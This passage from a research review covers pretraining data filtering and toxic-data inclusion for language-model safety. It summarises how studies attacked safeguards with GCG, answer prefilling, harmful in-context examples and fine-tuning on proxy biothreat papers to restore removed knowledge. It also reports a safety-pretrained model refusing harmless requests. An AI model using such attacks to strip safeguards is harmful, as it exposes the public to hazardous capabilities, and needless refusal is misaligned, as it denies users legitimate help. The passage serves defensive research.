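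The DPO result matters most for ordinary practice. DPO barely changed the clean model, but it cut the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 13.0 with a loss of only 2.73. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same tendency much more weakly, with the two models differing by about two points.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods, MEDA and INST, which label toxic text in the training corpus. MEDA attaches a numerical toxicity score to each passage. INST adds a sentence before each passage stating whether it is toxic, and users later put the harmless label at the start of a prompt to request harmless text. MEDA and INST scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, better than prompting or weak steering of the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, barely below the untreated model.

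The last test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. This 15-request gap could easily be chance, and strong steering also damaged the 10% model's predictions.

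### Should developers keep toxic text?

Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to a small, clean corpus made small models easier to detoxify. This finding is narrower than their claim of a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data.

Total text grew along with the 4chan share, so the models differ in quantity as well as content. Li and colleagues checked the effect of quantity by comparing models at the same number of training tokens, and MMLU scores stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. But they reported this check only for MMLU, where guessing yields 25% and models this small have little room to get worse. The toxicity experiments had no control in which the extra text was harmless. More text alone is an unlikely explanation, because the 10% model predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean one. A more likely explanation is that any large amount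 of informal, argumentative forum text would have helped.

A larger problem is that all the toxic text came from one 4chan board with its own slang and obsessions. A model could learn to separate text that sounds like 4chan from everything else, and steering it away from that style would remove a lot of what Perspective API flags. Polite contempt or abuse in a workplace email might still be as hard to separate from harmless text as before. An obvious test would be to add toxic text from one source to the training data and measure control over toxic text from another.

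The 10% figure also doesn't translate into a filter setting. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of OpenWebText scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective API, while Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 with the same threshold. Developers must choose how much of the mixed, mostly mild toxicity in a web crawl to delete, whereas Li and colleagues added nearly pure 4chan text and tested no share between 0% and 5%. They also chose the 10% model because it had the best steered score on ToxiGen, then reported its score on ToxiGen, which slightly favours it. They say others should determine the share empirically for themselves.

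Finally, the benefit lasts only while the steering or the instruction is in use. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and the base model without it is more toxic than the clean one. A company that serves its model through its own interface can accept this risk more easily than a developer that releases weights.

### Later evidence on text models

Later studies also found that toxic text makes the base model worse. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences reduced bias significantly and hurt performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the effect on bias depended on the content of the deleted sentences as well as their number. Li and colleagues' toxicity results lack this kind of control, though this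 study measured social bias in untreated models. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences, instead of deleting them, reduced bias surprisingly little.

Other researchers have tried to reduce what models learn from toxic text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the raw text before training and reports substantially lower toxicity with slightly worse writing. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output, then suppresses their effect during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in untreated models and up to three times less than with alternatives such as DPO. Li and colleagues' results suggest that DPO is a weak baseline here, because it did little for a model trained with no added toxic text.

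A middle course is to keep the information but change its form. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores web text for harm, then adds rephrased versions that put the harmful material in context and explain why it is harmful. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety-oriented text enters training and found that, under standard generation, models benefited when it was introduced at the start or a fifth of the way through. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, still produced unsafe text under GCG and under an attack that supplies the first words of its answer. SafeLM also refused harmless requests, including one about a baby product. O'Brien and colleagues jailbroke models from the *Safety Pretraining* project by placing examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

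O'Brien and colleagues propose that one line of research concerns knowledge and the other behaviour. Filtering can keep a model from learning facts, such as those about pathogens, but it may do little against a behaviour like abuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a reason. A model with no medical text in its training data can easily learn to refuse medical questions, because it only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Toxic statements mostly use ordinary words, so a model can learn to spot them only if it has seen how people combine those words. On this account, Li and colleagues' result does not justify keeping hazardous technical documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies text about AI systems, agrees with Li and colleagues that negative examples are valuable but adds that developers may still need to filter especially harmful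 ones.

Replicating Li and colleagues' experiment on a larger model, with total text held constant and toxic text from several sources, would address most of the objections to it. No one seems to have done this yet.

### A contrary result from image generation

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a more tightly controlled dose experiment on text-to-image models. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps on corpora that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity and weapons. They then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe content. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. A second seed reproduced these rates within 0.4 percentage points.

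Friedrich and colleagues also separated the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when those images made up 1.2% of a corpus of almost 8 million, and 26.2% were unsafe when they made up 9.6% of a corpus of 1 million. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

On untreated models this agrees with Li and colleagues, whose base models also became more toxic with more toxic training data. The two studies differ on what happens after treatment, but the image study does not really test the claim, because Friedrich and colleagues did not steer their models or tune them on preferences. They note that post-training with reinforcement learning remains untested. An image generator of this kind also does not need to recognise that a request is hateful, whereas a language model must do so to refuse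 it. Longpre and colleagues found that this ability declined under filtering.

With safe prompts, about 1% of the image models' outputs were unsafe, whatever the dose of unsafe training images. Language models, by contrast, produced toxic text from harmless openings when Gehman and colleagues tested them, though they drew 25 continuations per opening and counted the opening as a failure if any one was toxic.

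Two of these findings are also relevant to text models, and they are warnings to both sides. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged still left 13.6% of outputs unsafe, apparently because the model could combine harmless elements into something harmful, so filtering the training data does not guarantee a safe model. And when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive, entirely safe images, unsafe output rose in all of them. It rose by 8.7 points for the model with no unsafe training images, which remained the safest, and by 4.4 to 6.0 points for the others trained on about 8 million images. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their detoxified models further, so it is unknown whether the 10% model would keep its advantage after a user adapted it to an unrelated task, or would drift back towards the toxicity of its base model.

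## Filtering hazardous knowledge out before training

Filtering may work better against hazardous knowledge than against abuse, because detailed facts about dangerous pathogens appear in only a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, while other openly documented experiments on filtering for safety had used models with fewer than 2 billion.

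O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public. Developers had tried to protect such models with safeguards added after pretraining, but attackers could consistently undo these within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. The team reasoned that an attacker would have more trouble restoring knowledge the model had never acquired.

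### The two-stage filter

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with papers compiled by the developers of WMDP, 24,453 containing proxy knowledge about biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of the proxy papers and extract technical terms that rarely appear in general text. In a second pass, Llama checked that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. The team then kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the proxy papers. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, ranging from the names of obscure viruses to "bioinformatics".

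The first stage of the filter searches each document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the corpus, stay in without further checks. This stage uses only ordinary text search, so it takes little compute even for 400 million documents.

In the second stage, a classifier checks the documents that the blocklist flagged. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classification, on 198,184 labelled documents. Because the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or an exam, the training set included research papers and versions of them that another Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. It also included web pages that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 had labelled. The classifier scores each document in chunks, and the filter deletes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, so even a weak sign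 of hazardous content is enough.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions. The strong filter deletes everything the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter treats pretraining text the same way but uses both stages on midtraining text, where it deleted 4.96% of documents. The two filters therefore differ only on midtraining text, which makes up one eleventh of the training tokens. The team replaced the documents it deleted from midtraining with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

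Running both stages on the whole corpus took about a day and a half on 80 processors. Generating labelled examples, training the classifier and running the filter together added 0.83% to the computation for one model, or 0.61% for the weak filter.

In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of proxy documents, but these came either from the same collection as the papers that had supplied its terms or from web pages it had already flagged. The blocklist's terms are in English, and the test provides little evidence of how well they catch hazardous text with unusual vocabulary.

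The filter also deletes a lot of harmless text, which the team accepted in order to let fewer hazardous documents through. The documents it removed from midtraining, even after the classifier's review, included a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

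### The models

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, then ran midtraining on 50 billion more. Half of the midtraining text was new material from DCLM. The rest was mainly academic papers and instruction exercises, with smaller amounts from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They chose a more scientific mixture than Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio. Training took about five days per model on 128 processors. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs.

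The models had no post-training, because the tests consist of single questions and don't require a conversational model. The unfiltered model is also weak for its size. It answered 52.8% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, against 67.3% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 72.4% for the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model.

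### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To find out how many questions had this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) the four answers to each question without the question itself. The models scored between 50% and 55%. Memorization of the benchmark probably doesn't explain all three scores, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

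The team made two corrected versions of the test. For WMDP-Bio Robust, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, they stopped showing the four answers side by side. Instead, they measured how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question. For an answer consisting of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, following a question q, the score is

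score = [log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)] / n,

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n prevents short answers from winning merely because they have fewer tokens to predict. The model cannot compare the answers with each other, so it cannot use clues such as relative length. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

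The robust subset may exclude too many questions. A model that has learned the subject can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four, even without seeing the question, so some of the removed questions probably did measure knowledge. Filtering lowered scores much more on the 405 removed questions than on the 868 that remained. With the strong filter, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.1% on the removed questions and from 43.2% to 34.7% on the others.

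### What the filtered models had learned

The table shows percentage accuracy for the unfiltered model and for four models trained with different combinations of the two stages. PIQA tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, and LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Robust | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
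|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

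All four filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the cloze questions. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they still scored 9 to 12 points above guessing, so filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. The remaining margin could come from shortcuts that the screening missed, general biology useful for the questions, or proxy text that got past the filter. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the four models were trained separately and scored within three points of each other on both tests.

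The filter could have removed some multiple-choice questions, so the team also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer of them. They trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice items, after applying the blocklist to those items. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

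General ability hardly changed. The largest difference in the table is on LAMBADA, where every filtered model did better than the unfiltered one, and the weak-filter model did so by seven points. Removing virology is unlikely to make a model better at predicting missing words, so the gain probably reflects chance or the text that replaced the deleted documents. A difference of a point or two on the other tests is therefore weak evidence of a real change. O'Brien and colleagues separately divided MMLU into 53 subjects unrelated to biology and a set of school and college biology questions, and found only minor effects. They left virology out of both groups because it overlaps with WMDP-Bio, so neither group measures how much legitimate virology the models failed to learn.

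### Comparison with safeguards added after training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which had been the most tamper-resistant of the methods that alter a finished model in an earlier comparison. Circuit breaking trains small sets of additional weights at several depths of the model to keep its activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn them at a right angle to their original direction on text about the unwanted subject. Later parts of the model have learned to use the original direction, so they can't use the new activations and the answer becomes incoherent.

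They also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Each step of this method first searches for small changes to the activations that bring back the unwanted answers, then trains the model not to give those answers even with the changes in place. The aim is to expose knowledge the model still holds but no longer displays, so that training can act on it.

Before any tampering, filtering the data and applying circuit breaking to an unfiltered model worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on cloze questions. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, while filtering did better on average against a version of the GCG attack that searches for a single string to use with every question.

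The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP proxy papers, the collection from which the benchmark's developers had drawn the questions. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights, and two trained only small sets of added weights. Previous work on comparable models had used at most 3,000 steps, with one example per step. O'Brien and colleagues report that every model improved on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning.

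The attack took little compute. Each run used about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with roughly 15,600 to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run several thousand more. They argue that suitable text would be harder to get. The developers of WMDP reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and hazardous text might be harder to compile than a harmless substitute. This argument is plausible but untested. The proxy papers came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker who didn't need exam questions or expert labels might spend much less.

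The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, but did not change the filtered models' scores. The result is good evidence that the circuit-breaking models still contained the knowledge, while the filtered models had much less of it to recover. It also makes the filtered models useful references for research on unlearning.

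One attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to new questions. Multiple-choice scores rose but cloze scores did not, so they suspect that the changes brought out general test-taking habits. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to worked examples in the prompt.

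### Where the defences failed

Filtering does not prevent a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when given only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also contained the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such text without help from the user.

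The team notes that the model may add little here, since the user could have run the search without it. This argument is less convincing for a long technical paper that a novice would struggle to follow. The team also sees a use for this behaviour when developers serve models through their own interfaces. They could train a model on filtered text and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for vetted users.

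Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts. But when the team fine-tuned the models on proxy papers before supplying the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking makes up for the main weakness of filtering only until someone fine-tunes the model, which anyone who downloads the weights can do.

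O'Brien and colleagues also hoped that teaching the models false information would protect them. They had Claude rewrite the proxy papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other altered the text radically, with constant references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the midtraining text of a filtered model. In the fine-tuning attacks, the models were slightly slower to improve on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the false documents gave no benefit and often raised the proxy scores. This was unexpected, since researchers at Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with invented documents. O'Brien's team suspects that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the test questions, and that documents written one at a time did not add up to a coherent set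 of false beliefs.

### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

In two later studies, filtering also withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning a subject after pretraining, but its estimated advantage was much smaller. Both studies use medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and RMU as the unlearning method. RMU pushes a trained model's activations towards a random direction on text about the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that restoring a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical performance took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after filtering out individual tokens.

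In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters on a web corpus after removing the fifth of the text most related to medicine. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. For the largest filtered model, this took only about 100,000 tokens. Also applying RMU, an unlearning method, to that model raised the number to about 150,000.

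The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 3,000 times as many tokens as the one in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two teams measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi also used the fastest training settings they could find for each model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for their attacks. The two experiments also differ in model size and subject, so neither figure is a general estimate of how many tokens filtering can withstand.

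Filtering out medical text also weakened the model's knowledge of biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, loss on the correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.44, compared with 1.27 for medicine and 0.03 for general knowledge. A biothreat filter could well have a similar effect on ordinary virology, although the medical filter removed more than twice the share of text that the *Deep Ignorance* filters did.

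Glarou and Jaggi's main proposal is to use the removed documents during pretraining as examples of what not to learn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model then had to train on about 2.1 million tokens of PubMed text to catch up with the unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. General ability suffered little, but loss on biology rose by 0.59, somewhat more than with filtering alone. The gain over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at the largest size, although they pretrained each model with only one seed. They acknowledge that 2.1 million tokens is still tiny, about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

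### Does removing information guarantee resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) that a model whose weights contain no information about hazardous knowledge is not necessarily slow to acquire it.

They measure information with mutual information, written I(D; W), which expresses how much one could learn about a dataset D by looking at the weights W. If a filter removes all of D before training, and D is independent of the remaining text, then I(D; W) = 0. Let T be the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs to restore the unwanted ability. A guarantee based on information alone would be a function B such that

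B(I(D; W)) ≤ T

for every model of the kind in question. Rosati and colleagues' objection is that many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Converting one set into another loses no information, so I(D; W) stays the same. But fine-tuning changes each set differently, so T can be large for one and small for another. Because B depends only on the information, it has to give all of them the same number, and that number cannot be larger than the T of the fastest.

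A model can regain a missing ability in as little as one fine-tuning step. For example, a model with a single weight a might output a·x for an input x of 1 or −1, where the correct answer is x. With a = 0 the model always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. The squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one fine-tuning step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. One step is enough because the model lacked only the last connection between the input and the answer.

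A real filtered model could be in a similar position, though to a much lesser degree. I(D; W) covers only one set of documents, and other text can also help a model learn the subject. A model that has learned cell biology from permitted text may need relatively little further training to learn what the filter removed.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned both on 1,172 of the original WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and kept 100 questions for testing. They repeated this three times with the questions in a different order. They also made a version of each model that gave the same outputs but was designed to learn faster during fine-tuning for the filtered model and more slowly for the unfiltered one. Making these versions took little computation and no further training or data. The table gives accuracy in per cent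 after the attack.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, slower version | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, faster version | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The faster version of the filtered model caught up completely on the questions used in the attack, but not on the unseen ones. The slower version of the unfiltered model contains everything the unfiltered model learned, yet on unseen questions it ended slightly below the filtered model as released. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. O'Brien and colleagues had cited earlier arguments that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that knowledge is absent. This result weakens those arguments, at least where the evidence comes from fine-tuning alone. The Wikipedia test and the scores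 before tampering remain separate evidence that the filtered models learned less.

The experiment is a limited measure of how well filtering works. Accuracy on the attack questions can rise through memorisation, so the unseen questions matter more, and on those the filtered model remained six points behind. With only 100 test questions, that gap could be due to chance, or the true gap could be larger. Rosati and colleagues drew their questions from the full benchmark, including those with shortcuts, so part of the gain may come from learning what a correct answer usually looks like. They also did not run a faster version of the unfiltered model. An attacker could choose the fastest version of either model, and the unfiltered one might then be ahead again.

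Rosati and colleagues claim in their introduction that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights are expressed. Later they limit this conclusion to their runs and training budget, which was about 3% of the steps in the original attack. They describe the result as a limit on what information alone can guarantee, and accept that filtering may still slow an attacker down. They also acknowledge that the effect depends on their use of full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. If an attacker trains only some of the weights and leaves those that differ between versions fixed, the advantage can disappear. Their mathematical result covers only the simplest form of gradient descent, so other training methods need separate analysis. The finding may therefore not apply to the two runs in *Deep Ignorance* that trained only added weights.

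O'Brien and colleagues had written that they did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hoped it would be enough against people with little data. They also invited others to look for cases where their models resist tampering less well than the original experiments suggested. They do not seem to have replied to Rosati and colleagues, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison over 10,000 steps with both models in their fastest form.

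## Filtering by token, and confining knowledge instead of deleting it

A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents, so if a long, otherwise harmless article contains one paragraph about a dangerous subject, the filter must either delete the article or keep the paragraph. The filter also depends on accurate labels, which are expensive to get for billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* filter at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Researchers have tried to ease both problems by filtering individual tokens, by confining what a model learns from the target text to weights they can later delete, and by training the model against the excluded text.

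### Labelling single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology. They chose medicine over a hazardous subject because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

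Medical content is spread thinly through this corpus, and about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting them would remove as much non-medical text as medical text.

No large text collection has every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations into thousands of components, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They used a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Anthropic's Claude models describe each component and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. A token counted as medical if at least two of these components responded to it very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that all of "insert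 the catheter" counted as medical, not just the last word.

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical word can depend on what comes after it. This classifier matched the labels better than one built on the larger ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues had used.

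They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. The text stays coherent, though the model may still learn something about medicine from reading the medical tokens. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, which hides its content completely but leaves gaps in the sentence.

To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering consistently predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. Their largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them, asked how adults get botulism, named bullying and social media as causes. These models lost a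 little biology knowledge but no knowledge of other sciences.

Token removal also made refusals easier to train. After the same training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the token-filtered models were poor at distinguishing medical fields, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer neurology questions but refuse ones about infectious disease.

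### What happens in larger models

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown in training. Let C be the computation spent on a filtered model, and C₀ the computation with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text. The slowdown is

C / C₀.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

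The second figure needs some caution because it probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the models that were trained. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size. An unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would therefore have about 22 million parameters, but the main series starts at 61 million.

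The trend in fine-tuning attacks is also less encouraging. Larger models needed less medical text, as a share of pretraining, to catch up with the unfiltered model, whichever method had been used. That share fell faster for RMU, which is why token filtering looks relatively stronger at larger sizes.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefit could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that a filter correctly keeps.

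### The effect of wrong labels

To see how much label quality matters, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so flipping one label in 20 raises the error rate to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but once the error rate was high, further errors made little difference.

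A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it removes nearly all the target text and a lot of harmless text too. Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn general knowledge from what remained, although they did worse overall. Training a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are much easier to get, made it only slightly less effective.

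Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, so filtering only the midtraining text would probably achieve little.

Even perfect subject labels would not identify exactly the right tokens, because a token can help a model learn medicine without being about medicine. Estimating each token's influence on the unwanted ability is more direct. *Bergson* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on text mostly about biological threats. Filtering out tokens by estimated influence raised the loss on the biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering tokens at random. Nobody appears to have filtered a pretraining corpus this way.

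### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues kept the target text in the corpus and controlled where the model stored what it learned from that text. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a variant of the earlier technique gradient routing. A gradient is the correction that training calculates for each weight. Before training, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for the target subject, along with 64 of the layer's 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units, which process each position in the text separately.

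Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as target, the model makes its predictions as usual, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text that is confidently harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- On everything else, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

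Gradient masking's advantage over filtering comes from how it handles target text that nobody has labelled. A filter leaves this text in the corpus, and the model learns from it in full. Under gradient masking, the reserved weights already hold knowledge of the subject, so the model tends to use them when it meets similar text, and the corrections fall mostly on them. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the size of the corrections from unlabelled examples to each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Target text produced far larger corrections to the reserved weights than harmless text did. The ordinary weights received corrections of similar size from both, so the size of the corrections does not fully explain the result.

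They measured leakage in a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to learn as much Spanish as the masked model did, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million such tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition. Leakage in masked models fell as their size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

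Spanish is an easy target because many of its words never occur in English. Biology is harder to separate from related subjects, so Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared masking with a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each model's loss as a reduction in computation, so 95% means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 95% less computation.

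| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and did much less damage to related sciences than the strict filter. But it made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, whereas the filtered models improved because the same amount of training included more general text. With perfect labels, filtering would be the better choice. In the bilingual experiment, filtering matched masking at removing Spanish only when the labels missed none of it.

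Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text. The model treated with RMU recovered after 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered one after 85 million, and the masked and strictly filtered ones after 92 million. Some of the masked model's resistance came from its slightly lower general ability. Compared with filtered models stopped early to match that ability, it was only about as resistant as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

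Masking can in principle yield two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted users and a public one with the reserved weights deleted. The version that removed biology best was a poor complete model because it had an 85% penalty on biology even before deletion. Looser masking cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was 88%, slightly below what filtering achieved.

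### Training against the excluded text

DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method of training a model against the text that a filter removes, uses different thresholds for deleting text and for training against it. The deletion threshold caught 99% of medical documents, though fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. Deleting a document by mistake loses some useful text. Because training against the wrong document teaches the model to be bad at something harmless, they did this with only the most medical 5% of the corpus, where 94% of the documents were medical. They did not test the method with a worse classifier.

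The suppression steps add about 2% to the computation. They also need their own running averages of past corrections, used to set the size and direction of each step, which raises memory use by a third to a half. When suppression steps and ordinary training steps shared these averages, the model looked much worse at medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the difference vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also harmed the model's ability in biology far more than keeping them separate.

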